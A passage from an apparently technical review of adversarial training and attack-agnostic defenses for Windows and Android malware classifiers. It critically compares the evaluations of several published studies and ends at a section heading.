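For the Neris botnet, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use. A network that stops relying on this feature when trained on PGD examples is also harder for FENCE to fool. Some overlap in the features they change is expected, since both attacks follow the gradient of the target network. AIMED does not use a gradient, so its search is not directed towards the features that PGD changes most.

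### Problems with the explanation

Direction and aggressiveness separate the malware case from the others, but they don't predict how much training on examples that take little compute to generate will help. The similarity in direction is about the same for film reviews (0.89) as for Neris (0.88), and the aggressiveness values match much more closely for film reviews. Yet on film reviews, these examples raised robust accuracy against TextFooler only from 5.49% to 9.34%, while PGD training made the Neris detector fully robust to FENCE.

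Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the partial result to TextFooler's examples being spread more widely than DeepWordBug's. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's dispersion score was 71.7% higher. But the score sums each example's distance from the centre of its group, so an attack that produces more successful examples can score higher without covering a wider area.

The malware figures are also hard to interpret. The three attacks compared with AIMED all had a mean similarity to it of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.17, although PGD and MoEvA2 changed very different sets of features. This agreement would be surprising if the researchers compared the changes each attack made, but expected if they compared the whole altered feature vectors, because the three attacks barely changed the files and so produced nearly the same vector. The paper's wording allows either reading. If they compared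 whole vectors, 0.39 mostly reflects how much AIMED changes a file and is weak evidence of the direction in which PGD moves it.

A small number of extreme examples probably account for much of AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the two entries have almost certainly been swapped. Aggressiveness can't be negative, and MoEvA2's values average 0.02 over at most 1,500 examples, so they can't vary that widely. AIMED may still be far more aggressive than PGD in the typical case, but the mean doesn't show by how much.

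The researchers generated the PGD examples by attacking a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow. They trained the network on the same data, and it had the same AUC as the forest, 0.91. An example that fools the network may not fool the forest, in which case it exposes no error in the forest to correct. So the PGD row may partly show that examples made for one model are of little use for another.

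This probably isn't the whole explanation, because MoEvA2's examples didn't help either. MoEvA2 needs no gradient, and the paper mentions the substitute network only for PGD, so MoEvA2 likely attacked the forest directly. Still, the botnet and malware experiments differ in the model, the training method and whether PGD attacked the model under test. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast that the researchers attribute to direction and aggressiveness.

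### Android detectors trained on realisable and unrealisable attacks

Bostani and colleagues varied more of these factors within one study. Their framework, Rubik, lets an experimenter change the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training settings one at a time. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they report training more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, which took over six months. They compared a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine.

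They trained detectors with PGD, JSMA, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, but tested them only against PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which produce realisable examples. A detector trained on PGD or JSMA was therefore always tested against attacks it had not seen. The neural network's gains in robustness with the DREBIN features were as follows:

| Trained on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
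|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training the network on PK-Greedy protected it well against that attack but hardly at all against EvadeDroid, although both attacks produce working apps. Training on JSMA, whose examples need not match any real app, protected it almost as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid. A defender who tested only against PK-Greedy would have judged the PK-Greedy-trained network slightly better.

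One possible reason is that PK-Greedy can add only features that come with the pieces of benign code available to it, so training may repeatedly use the same groups of features. JSMA picks whichever features most influence the output, without having to find code that contains them, so its examples may expose a wider range of the network's weaknesses.

Bostani and colleagues found that non-linear models trained on DREBIN features were more robust after JSMA training than after PGD training. The min-max formula would favor PGD, whose examples fooled an undefended network with higher confidence, but it measures the worst case over the whole perturbation set. If that set includes many feature vectors that no app can have, training on a stronger attack may correct errors that real attackers could never exploit.

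Allowing larger changes during training didn't solve this problem. Bostani and colleagues also trained detectors on PGD examples with between 100 and 800 of 10,000 features changed, while keeping the test attackers' limits the same. The linear model didn't benefit. The neural network improved slightly against EvadeDroid, and the decision tree improved against PK-Greedy at some settings, but overall, allowing more than about 90 changes helped little.

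### The effect of compact features

The choice of features strongly affected whether training on realisable examples carried over. The RAMDA list has 379 features, compared with 10,000 in the DREBIN list. The next table shows how Bostani and colleagues rate each model's robustness after training on a realisable attack.

| Features | Trained on | Neural network | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
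| DREBIN | PK-Greedy | High against PK-Greedy | Very low | Low, and only against PK-Greedy |
| DREBIN | EvadeDroid | Low against EvadeDroid, very low against PK-Greedy | Very low | Low, and only against EvadeDroid |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | High against PK-Greedy | High | Moderate |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | Very high | Moderate against EvadeDroid, high against PK-Greedy | Moderate |

With DREBIN features, training on one realisable attack (EvadeDroid or PK-Greedy) gave little or no protection against the other. With the compact RAMDA feature list, protection was much broader. The decision tree trained on EvadeDroid even resisted PK-Greedy better than it resisted EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA also made the neural network fairly robust with RAMDA features, so their advantage isn't limited to training on realisable examples.

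A simplified calculation shows why a shorter feature list might help. Suppose two attacks each change 50 features chosen at random. The number of features changed by both would average 0.25 with a list of 10,000 and about 6.6 with a list of 379. Real attacks don't choose features at random, but a short list leaves them fewer ways to differ, so a model trained to resist one attack has already been trained on more of the changes the other makes.

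Bostani and colleagues expect blind spots to be smaller in a low-dimensional space and therefore easier for training to cover. But RAMDA differs from DREBIN in more than the number of features. Its features are also denser, meaning that a typical app has a larger share of them, and they record different information about the app. A compact feature list can also make an undefended model more robust, so the researchers recommend measuring improvement relative to each model's undefended robustness. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of representation matters, but it doesn't isolate the number of features as the cause.

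The type of classifier also matters. According to Bostani and colleagues, a linear model has so little flexibility that adjusting its weights to new adversarial examples may undo earlier corrections, while a deep network can often fit the new examples and keep the earlier corrections. In their experiments, training on unrealisable examples usually lowered the linear model's performance on unaltered apps but left the neural network's about the same. Training on realisable examples did not affect performance on unaltered apps for any of the three models.

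### Which features the attacks have in common

Bostani and colleagues draw what they call a joint feature-importance plot to see whether adversarial training covers the features that a later attack will use. For each feature, the horizontal axis shows how many samples had it altered during training, and the vertical axis shows how many had it altered by the attack used in the test. Contours show where features are concentrated.

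Suppose that training and testing each involve 1,000 altered apps. A feature that changed in 900 of the training examples and 800 of the attack examples appears near the top right, which means the model was trained on many changes to a feature the attacker relies on. A feature that changed in 900 training examples but no attack examples appears at the bottom right, and training on those changes did not help against this attack. A feature at the top left is a warning sign, because the attacker changes it often but it was rarely or never altered in training.

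The plots for a neural network trained on EvadeDroid show some features near the top right for both EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy. A network trained on JSMA with RAMDA features shows a similar overlap. Both networks resisted the attacks well. Bostani and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how closely the features altered in training match those attackers target.

Their conclusion fits the botnet result, where PGD and FENCE both relied on the same port, and the Windows malware result, where MoEvA2 left out the imported functions that AIMED changes. But in the Windows experiment PGD altered almost every feature, including nearly all those that AIMED uses, and still gave no protection, so overlap in features can't be enough. The size of the changes probably matters too, at least for features that aren't simply present or absent.

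A joint plot also does not show which features change together. An attacker may need to add ten benign features at once to hide a malicious app. The training examples could alter each of those features many times, but never all ten together. A large overlap can therefore make a defense look better prepared than it is.

### Smooth decision boundaries

Another possible explanation is that training works by smoothing the model's decision boundary. If the boundary is jagged, a small change to a file might move it across. Bostani and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the boundary's *roughness*, which they estimated from how often the model's prediction changed when they randomly varied training samples within the perturbation budget.

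The table gives roughness and robust accuracy against PK-Greedy for models trained on PGD examples with RAMDA features. Each budget is the maximum number of features that could change in training.

| Model | Budget 50: roughness, robust accuracy | Budget 55: roughness, robust accuracy | Budget 60: roughness, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.82, 55.7% | 0.82, 58.6% | 0.84, 57.8% |
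| Linear model | 0.26, 74.6% | 0.31, 76.0% | 0.26, 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16, 58.1% | 0.13, 18.8% | 0.17, 49.2% |

The decision tree had the smoothest boundary of the three models at every budget, but never the highest robust accuracy. When the budget rose from 50 to 55, its boundary became slightly smoother and its robust accuracy fell by 39 points. The neural network had by far the roughest boundary, yet it was about as robust as the decision tree at a budget of 50 and much more robust at 55.

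These results make sense because the measure uses random changes to an app. A model can give the same answer for almost all of them and still fail on the few that an attack is designed to find.

The nine models show that a smooth boundary doesn't guarantee robustness, but they are too few to show that smoothness never helps, especially since they cover only one training attack and one test attack. The sudden drop for the decision tree may also be partly due to chance. Bostani and colleagues observed that the same model trained twice with the same settings could score differently on unaltered apps, and they advise fixing the random seed in large studies instead of repeating every run.

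### Why the two studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is over whether training on unrealisable examples improves robustness. It didn't help at all in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, but in Bostani and colleagues' study it often helped and sometimes protected better than training on realisable ones. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Bostani and colleagues |
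|---|---|---|
| Files | Windows programs | Android apps |
| Model | Random forest | Neural network, decision tree and linear model |
| Features | 24,222, of mixed types | 10,000 or 379, all yes-or-no |
| Method | Adversarial retraining | Adversarial training |
| Unrealisable attacks | PGD, MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2 | PGD and JSMA |
| Realisable test attacks | AIMED | PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid |

The training method may well be the cause. Bostani and colleagues used adversarial training, which can correct errors that remain after earlier rounds. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead trained their forest on a fixed set, which included examples aimed at a different model. When they used adversarial training on botnet traffic, their unrealisable examples worked very well.

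The type of feature may matter just as much. An attack on yes-or-no features either adds a feature or leaves it alone, so if JSMA and PK-Greedy add the same feature, they change it by the same amount. With numerical features such as byte frequencies, PGD can change a feature by a small fraction of the amount that AIMED does. The mismatch in aggressiveness that Dyrmishi and colleagues found is therefore much less likely on Android, as long as the attacks have similar budgets.

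These two differences could also explain why the studies disagree about whether more examples help. Bostani and colleagues found that all three types of model became more robust when a larger share of the malware in each round of training was altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no benefit from using four times as many examples, but their additional examples probably stayed as close to the original files as the first 1,500. More examples can help much more when they expose new weaknesses than when they repeat a change the model already handles.

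The choice of classifier is harder to assess. Of the classifiers Bostani and colleagues tested, the decision tree is perhaps the closest to a random forest, and it did worse than their neural network with DREBIN features. But it was a single tree of depth five, trained with gradients like a neural network, so a forest of 100 ordinary trees could respond quite differently to adversarial examples.

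Windows programs themselves don't seem to be the reason, because Lucas and colleagues also made a Windows detector more robust with altered files that were not valid programs.

### What remains correlation

In both studies, researchers trained models on existing attacks, observed which training attacks gave protection against which others, and then looked for properties that matched the results. They did not vary the similarity of two attacks while keeping everything else the same. Attacks that differ in direction also differ in size, in the features they change, and in how they search. With so few attacks, several explanations can fit the results equally well.

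The data can also affect robustness independently of the attack. Bostani and colleagues found that models trained on the APIGraph dataset were often more robust than those trained on DREBIN20. Malicious and benign apps were easier to tell apart in APIGraph, which may have helped the models learn features that are hard for an attacker to imitate.

A more direct test would take one low-compute attack and change a single property at a time. For example, an experimenter could restrict PGD to the features that AIMED alters, then increase the size of the changes in steps while keeping the number of examples and the model fixed. If robustness to AIMED rose with each step, size would be a cause of the robustness and not just correlated with it. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose something similar for future work, by steering low-compute attacks toward known realisable examples and matching their aggressiveness.

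Even if such an experiment succeeded, a defender would need examples from the realisable attack to measure its direction, its aggressiveness or the features it alters. These measures can help a defender find a less demanding substitute for training on a known attack, but a defender can't use them to predict whether the defense will stop an attack without having examples of it.

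## Comparisons of attack-specific and attack-agnostic defenses

A defender rarely has examples of the next attack. They can train a detector on many known attacks and hope that the new one resembles them, or choose a defense that needs no attack examples. To compare these approaches, researchers have to test both on attacks that were left out of training.

### Training on several attacks

Anyone who trains on several attacks has to decide how to combine them. Let ℓₐ(xᵢ; θ) be the loss on file xᵢ after attack a has altered it, and let K be the number of attacks. The trainer can minimise either the average loss over the attacks or the largest loss:

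$$\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\ell_a(x_i;\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\,\ell_a(x_i;\theta)$$

Suppose that three attacks on a malicious file give model P losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2, and give model Q a loss of 0.5 each time. P has the lower average loss, 0.47 against 0.5. But with the usual cross-entropy loss, 1.2 means that P gives the correct label a probability of only about 30%, so it misses the file after the third attack. Q gives the correct label about 61% each time and catches all three versions. An attacker who can choose among the attacks will use the third one against P, so the largest loss is a better guide than the average to what such an attacker can achieve.

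Resisting several attacks can also reduce accuracy. Suppose malware has two signs, and attack A can hide the first while attack B can hide the second. A detector that requires both signs fails against either attack. To resist both attacks, it has to flag any file with at least one sign. If no benign files have both signs, but 1% have only the first and another 1% have only the second, the false-positive rate rises from 0% to 2%.

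Experiments have found that training a model on attacks can reduce its detection of unaltered malware. For example, detection fell from 96% to 91% when Lucas and colleagues trained a model on Disp, IPR and Kreuk together.

Combining separate detectors can produce even more false positives. In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) tried a voting rule that flags a file if any member of an ensemble does. On Android, it wrongly flagged as many as 25% of benign apps. The ensemble that Li, Akil and Bertino propose would use the same rule with different members, so its false positive rate could be much lower, but they would need to measure it.

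It is also unclear how much training on a wider range of attacks helps against a new one. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), Li and Li combined several attack algorithms with several kinds of file change and trained on the strongest example found in each round. Rullo interprets their results as evidence that this variety did not make the detector robust to a broader range of future malware. One possible reason is that the strongest examples all expose similar weaknesses.

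Rullo also cites *Breaking Windows Malware Detection* (2026), by Zainab, Dyrmishi, Bostani and colleagues. According to Rullo, they found that training on adversarial examples helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against diverse attacks, and that the effectiveness and transferability of attacks varied substantially between models and datasets.

Adversarial training doesn't always give much protection, even against the kind of attack used in training. *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness* (Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that used the same kind of attack for training and testing in each experiment. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary Windows files and slightly improved detection of altered malware for only two of the five attacks.

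### Four defenses against twelve attacks

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* compared one attack-specific defense with three attack-agnostic ones. The main comparison used a small set of 398 Android apps, half of them malicious, with 330 permission features. The attack-specific defense was a neural network adversarially trained on dFGSM, a gradient attack that adds features. The attack-agnostic defenses were distillation, an ensemble of three networks with different architectures, and random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features during training and again for each classification.

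The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that evaded each model. It shows six of the twelve attacks.

| Attack | No defense | Trained on dFGSM | Distillation | Ensemble | Random nullification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 85.6 |
| dFGSM | 100 | **7.8** | 100 | 100 | 13.7 |
| rFGSM | 100 | 7.8 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 |
| JSMA | 100 | 27.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MalGAN | 77.1 | 62.5 | 95.8 | 12.5 | 100 |
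| Removing features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Removing and adding features | 100 | 25.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The adversarially trained network saw only one of the twelve attacks in training, yet it had or tied for the lowest evasion rate on nine of them. Distillation and the ensemble gave no protection against most of the strong attacks. So a defense that needs no attack examples can do much worse on unseen attacks than a model trained on one attack.

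The trained network resisted some attacks better than others, though. JSMA and dFGSM can both only add features, but JSMA succeeded 3.5 times as often. Attacks that removed features, which the training never allowed, succeeded every time.

The last row overstates the trained network's robustness. An attacker who can both add and remove features can choose only to remove them, so a good search should succeed at least as often as removal alone. The drop in attack success from 100% to 25.5% therefore reflects a weakness in the attack's search.

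The ensemble did far better than adversarial training against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to generate altered feature vectors. MalGAN chooses its generator by how well it fools a separate detector, so this test measures how well examples made for one model fool another. The ensemble failed against the gradient attacks, which suggests that it would also do worse here if an attacker targeted it directly.

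Random nullification had low evasion rates under dFGSM and rFGSM, but it isn't a useful defense because it missed 85.6% of unaltered malware. The paper attributes the method's erratic results to randomness. Averaging over several runs would probably not help, according to the paper, because the average would act like an ensemble, and ensembles had added little or no robustness.

These results come from roughly 50 malicious test apps, so one app changes a rate by about 2 percentage points. The paper gives no false-positive rates for this comparison. The trained network missed fewer unaltered malicious apps than the undefended one, so it may also have raised more false alarms.

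Tests of smoothing on Windows files have mostly compared it with an undefended model. Saha and colleagues and Lucas and colleagues both ran the Disp attack, however, which allows a rough comparison between smoothing and training on the attack. Disp succeeded about 90% of the time against both groups' undefended models, 1% to 42% of the time against Saha and colleagues' smoothed DRSM models, and 14% of the time against Lucas and colleagues' model trained on Disp. The two groups used different files and models, so the figures don't show which defense is better, but they suggest that a defense can reduce Disp's success rate to a similar range without training on it.

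### Bayesian adversarial training

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain instead of giving each one a single value. In practice, it averages the predictions of several networks that all fit the training data. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang et al., 2023) combines this idea with adversarial training. The method trains several copies of a network on PGD examples and adds a term that pushes the copies' weights apart, so that they are less likely to make the same errors. The PGD attack follows the average gradient of the copies, so it searches for changes that fool the whole group.

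The networks take 2,381 features of Windows programs as input, and one of the two training collections contains about 20 million samples. Doan and colleagues tested the networks on two attacks that none of them had trained on. One adds a section of 100,000 identical bytes to each of 7,137 viruses. For the other, which they call the Greedy Attack, they used a published set of 1,001 examples.

This table gives the percentage of altered malware detected.

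| Network | Constant padding | Greedy Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Bayesian | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary, trained on PGD | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Bayesian, trained on PGD | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The four rows show that the attack-agnostic Bayesian method alone improved detection by 3 and 8 percentage points, PGD training alone by 23 and 17, and the two together by 30 and 25. Training on one attack in feature space therefore helped much more against these unseen attacks than the attack-agnostic method did.

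In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, retraining a random forest on PGD examples gave no protection against AIMED. The results may differ because Doan and colleagues generated new examples against the network they were training. Another possible reason is that their test attacks were easier to resist, since the padding is the same for every file and nobody adapted either attack to the Bayesian network.

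Results for LightGBM, the tree-based detector, support this second explanation. With no defense, it detected 92.5% of the padded files, about as many as the ordinary network trained on PGD. It detected only 11.2% of the Greedy Attack's examples, but the undefended neural network detected 74.9% of them, so most of those examples had not evaded the kind of model that Doan and colleagues were defending.

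PGD aimed at the trained networks was much harder to resist. At a budget of 0.05 per feature, the Bayesian and ordinary versions both classified about 90% of the altered malware from the large collection correctly. At 0.1, accuracy fell to 62.9% for the Bayesian version and 47.7% for the ordinary one, and at 0.3 to 23.1% and 13.3%. The Bayesian version did better at every budget, but neither version withstood large changes.

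Doan and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network trained on PGD resists FGSM. At a budget of 0.3, it classified 92.2% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 30.8% of PGD examples. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, while PGD takes many steps within the same limits. The result shows that the network resists a weaker search, but it is little evidence that the network would resist new kinds of change.

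The paper gives two theoretical reasons to expect protection against real attacks. The first builds on Pierazzi and colleagues' result that robustness to every permitted feature change carries over to real files. PGD training doesn't establish such robustness, as the failures at larger budgets show. The second is a bound on the difference between the error rate R on ordinary files and the rate R_adv on altered ones:

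$$|R_{\text{adv}}-R|\le 1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,\theta)\,\log p(c\mid x_{\text{adv}},\theta)\Big)\Big]$$

Here, x is the original file, x_adv is its altered version, and p(c | x, θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to class c. Suppose a network gives an original malicious file a 90% probability of being malware. If it also gives the altered file 90%, the right-hand side is about 0.28. If it gives the altered file only 20%, the right-hand side is 0.77. The bound is therefore small only when the network already gives the two versions similar probabilities. Calculating it requires the altered files, so it offers no assurance about an attack with no examples yet.

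### How Phantomware makes synthetic malware

Rullo designed Phantomware for new malware campaigns, in which defenders may have only a few samples of a family. It starts from a trained MalConv, which summarises each file as 128 numbers before its last layer computes a score. Phantomware creates synthetic malware as sets of these numbers, without altering any files.

The method first selects benign files as starting points, called anchors. It takes the 1,000 whose representations lie closest to the known samples of the malware family, and another 1,000 from the outer edges of the benign collection, where training examples are sparse.

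Next, it works out which way to move the anchors. For each of the 128 positions i, it compares the average for the malware family, μ_M,i, with the average for the anchors, μ_G,i. It gives each difference a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the two groups are far apart relative to the variation within them. A synthetic sample m̃ is an anchor g moved in that direction:

$$\Delta_i=w_i\,(\mu_{M,i}-\mu_{G,i}),\qquad \tilde m=g+\alpha\,\Delta$$

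where α is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

Suppose each representation had only two numbers. The anchors average (2, 5) and the malware averages (6, 6), and both positions vary equally. The differences are 4 and 1, so the first position gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.25, which makes Δ = (4, 0.25). With α = 0.5, an anchor at (1, 4) becomes a synthetic malware sample at (3, 4.125). The sample has moved towards the malware mainly in the first position, which better separates the two groups.

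Phantomware retrains only MalConv's last layer, on 2,000 real files and 50 synthetic samples labelled as malware. Errors on the synthetic samples count double. Because many of these samples lie close to benign files, the retraining expands the region that the detector classifies as malicious.

Rullo correctly argues that an attack can't guarantee a supply of training examples, because a file may have no working version that evades the detector. But the defender loses little when the attack fails on such a file, because the detector already catches every working version of it. Phantomware can always produce synthetic samples, but future malware may not resemble them.

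### Phantomware against retraining on eleven attacks

The main test covered 57 malware families. For each family, Rullo trained MalConv with only five of the family's samples and tested it on the ten newest. MalConv detected 510 of the 570 test files and missed at least one in 23 families. With Phantomware, the total rose to 558. In those 23 families, detections rose from 170 to 218 of 230.

The improvement came with many more false alarms. The original MalConv wrongly flagged less than 1% of benign files, while the Phantomware versions flagged between 1% and 8%. Rullo doesn't test the original MalConv with a lower detection threshold, which would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the synthetic samples and how much from flagging more files.

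The attack-specific defense used the same retraining procedure as Phantomware, but with adversarial examples from eleven attacks instead of synthetic samples. It performed about as well as Phantomware except in five families, where Phantomware was better. Its false-positive rate was slightly higher on average and exceeded 10% in three families. Preparing Phantomware's data took about six minutes per family, while running all eleven attacks took 655 minutes.

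This comparison tested the defenses on new samples of real malware families, so it doesn't measure resistance to unseen evasion attacks. The eleven attacks were used only to train the competing defense. That defense was also a limited form of adversarial retraining. It could change only MalConv's last layer, so unlike the models that Lucas and colleagues trained, it couldn't learn to extract different information from a file.

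The results still depend heavily on which attack supplies the examples. The original detector caught one of ten test files from the Vflooder family. Retraining on five examples from an attack that extends the DOS header raised this to ten, while retraining on 49 examples from an attack that inserts content before a section raised it only to four. Rullo found that those 49 examples lay close together in MalConv's representation, which may explain why they helped so little.

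Rullo uses the same data to argue that attacks produce too few examples, citing an average of 1.383 per real sample, but that average is for a single attack. Together, the eleven attacks made 4,336 examples from 285 samples, or about 15 per sample. Every family had at least one example, though the number varied greatly between families.

### The 1,961 adversarial samples

Rullo also tested Phantomware on 1,961 adversarial samples from attacks it had not been trained on, and it detected 1,886 (96%). This is encouraging, but three features of the test make it easier than the figure suggests.

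The attacks targeted the original MalConv, which by design misses every one of these samples. The retrained version has a different decision boundary, which the attacks were not built to cross. Rullo concludes that Phantomware neutralises "adaptive adversarial threats", but no attack in the test used the retrained model's scores or gradients.

Second, an attack counted as successful once MalConv's malware score fell below 0.5. Some of the samples may lie just on the benign side of the boundary, and a detector that flags more files overall will catch many of those. The higher false-positive rate could therefore account for part of the 96%.

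Third, the samples appear to be altered versions of the five files per family already in the training data. Altered versions of unfamiliar malware could be harder to detect.

Rullo doesn't report results on the same samples for the rival detector that was retrained on adversarial examples. Those results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the rival had trained on examples from the same attacks. A fairer comparison would leave one attack out of the rival's training, then run that attack directly against both finished detectors, with both set to the same false-positive rate.

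### Tests that reuse the training attacks

Rullo makes a similar criticism of EXE-scanner, a detector by Kozak and colleagues (2025) trained only on adversarial examples. It runs after an existing detector and looks for malware that detector missed. Adding it raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97%. But according to Rullo, the same attacks produced both the training and the test examples.

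StratDef has the same limitation, although it combines many kinds of defense. Rashid and Such start with a pool of ordinary models, adversarially trained models and attack-agnostic defenses such as distillation and Sec-SVM. They simulate attackers of different strengths and score each model on its accuracy and error rates. The system keeps the best models and picks one at random for each file, so an attacker can't know which model will classify it. Higher-scoring models are usually more likely to be chosen.

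Rashid and Such tested StratDef against simulated attackers that use examples from eleven attacks on four substitute models. They also used these attack datasets to choose StratDef's models, so the main test contains no unseen attacks. The competing defenses that use adversarial training were also trained on examples from this pool, which came from malware in the test set. Their training and test data may therefore include altered versions of the same programs.

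In the hardest Android test, which contained only examples from the strongest simulated attacker, StratDef classified up to 52.6% of the examples correctly. The models with the most adversarial training reached just over 50%. A majority-vote ensemble reached at most 30%, and an undefended neural network 7%. Distillation and Sec-SVM were only about 10 to 15 percentage points better than the undefended models.

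StratDef therefore had at most a small advantage over its strongest rivals, and it often relied on models like them. The versions that set their probabilities by game theory used adversarially trained models most often. The large gap between these models and the attack-agnostic ones shows how well adversarial training works on known attacks, but it is little evidence of how either kind would do against a new one.

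### Filtering before adversarial training

ATWM, the hybrid defense by Li and colleagues, combines a filter with adversarial training. The filter splits a program into short stretches of bytes and discards those with very low entropy. Entropy ranges from 0 bits per byte, when every byte in a stretch is the same, to 8, when all 256 values appear equally often. The filter would probably remove the 100,000 identical bytes used as padding in Doan and colleagues' test.

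An attack that adds ordinary-looking content from benign programs would pass through the filter. To handle such attacks, ATWM trains the detector on files altered by replacing or inserting bytes, using either random bytes or bytes chosen with the model's gradient. This is meant to make the detector rely less on any one part of a file.

Li and colleagues report that ATWM improves resistance to three attacks on two datasets without reducing accuracy. But they designed its filter with a particular attack in mind, and the changes used in training resemble those made by many existing attacks. To find out how it handles unseen attacks, one would have to test the filter and the trained model separately on a kind of change that neither was built for.

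### The comparisons side by side

Only two of these studies tested both kinds of defense on attacks that the attack-specific detector wasn't trained on: the comparison of twelve attacks on Android and Doan and colleagues' test on Windows programs. In both, adversarial training did better than the attack-agnostic defenses against most of the unseen attacks. Those defenses were distillation, ensembles, random nullification and Bayesian networks, none of which guarantees robustness. Neither study included a monotonic model or a certified smoothing method, so the results don't show that adversarial training is better than the strongest attack-agnostic defenses.

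| Defense | Attacks used in building | Attacks in the test | Result | Effect on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on dFGSM | dFGSM | dFGSM and 11 unseen attacks | 3.9% to 100% evasion | Missed malware fell from 11.7% to 2.7%; false alarms not given |
| Distillation | None | The same 12 attacks | 100% evasion for most strong attacks | Accuracy fell from 93% to 91.6% |
| Bayesian network | None | Two unseen attacks | 72.5% and 83.1% detected | Better detection than an ordinary network at low false-positive rates |
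| Bayesian network with adversarial training | PGD | The same two unseen attacks | 99.9% detected for both | Slightly better than ordinary adversarial training |
| Retraining on eleven attacks | All eleven | New malware, without evasion attacks | Similar to Phantomware except in five families | More false alarms, over 10% in three families |
| Phantomware | None | Unseen attacks aimed at the original MalConv | 96% detected | False alarms rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8% |
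| EXE-scanner, as Rullo describes it | Several | The same attacks | Detection rose from 91% to over 97% | Not given |
| StratDef | Eleven | The same attacks | Up to 52.6% accuracy in the hardest Android test | False alarms generally low |
| ATWM | Random and gradient-based changes, plus a filter for one attack | Three attacks, partly anticipated | Better resistance reported | No loss of accuracy reported |

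## Tests with attacks the defenders did not choose

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defenses. They usually knew in advance which attacks they would use, and that knowledge can shape a defense even if the training data contains no examples of those attacks. For instance, Lucas and colleagues tuned GreedyBlock-training with the same three attacks they later used to test it. Designers may also stop testing once a few standard attacks have failed, without searching more thoroughly for one that works.

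If someone else picks the attack after the defense is finished, the defender can't fit the defense to it. But outside researchers who have invented an attack want it to succeed, so they may give it more knowledge or freedom than a real attacker has.

### A new attack on published Android defenses

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used σ-binary, an attack they designed for yes-or-no features, to test seven published defenses and an undefended neural network. The attack searches for the fewest feature changes that make a malicious app pass as benign. The apps came from Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, and every detector used the same 10,000 DREBIN features.

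Three of the defenses use adversarial training. AT-rFGSM trains on Al-Dujaili and colleagues' attack with random rounding, and AT-MaxMA, from Li and Li's *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, trains on a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA also trains on a mixture and adds a second model that flags inputs that look adversarial. The other four (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) pair an ordinary malware detector with a second model of this kind.

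The attack was white-box and adaptive, so an altered app had to get past both models. The table gives attack success rates when the attack could change up to 10 features, up to 50, or any number. The last column gives the share of benign apps wrongly flagged when the system treats every suspicious app as malware.

| Defense | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
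| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |
| KDE | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DLA | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4.28% |
| DNN+ | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 6.22% |
| ICNN | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 10.63% |

Adding a second model to an ordinary detector gave almost no protection. With 10 changes, the attack succeeded against the four systems built this way about as often as against the undefended network.

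Adversarial training helped when the attack could change only a few features. The median successful attack needed 4 changes against the undefended network, 10 against AT-rFGSM, which trained on one attack, and 30 against AT-MaxMA, which trained on a mixture. The mixture gave better protection, at least up to 50 changes, but it also caused more false alarms. With no limit on changes, the attack defeated every defense at least 94% of the time.

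The detectors weren't set to a common false-positive rate, so some of the robustness may come from flagging more apps. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because ICNN flagged slightly more benign apps than PAD-SMA but was still as easy to evade as the undefended network.

The results are less clear for attack-agnostic defenses as a group, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't say which of the second models were trained on adversarial examples. KDE is probably the closest to attack-agnostic, since it looks for unusual activity inside the malware detector, and it failed along with the rest.

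All of these tests were run in feature space, so an attacker who has to build a working app may do less well. The attack also makes the same kind of change as the attacks used in training and differs mainly in how it searches for changes, so the test doesn't show how these defenses would handle a new kind of change.

### Why PAD-SMA had looked more robust

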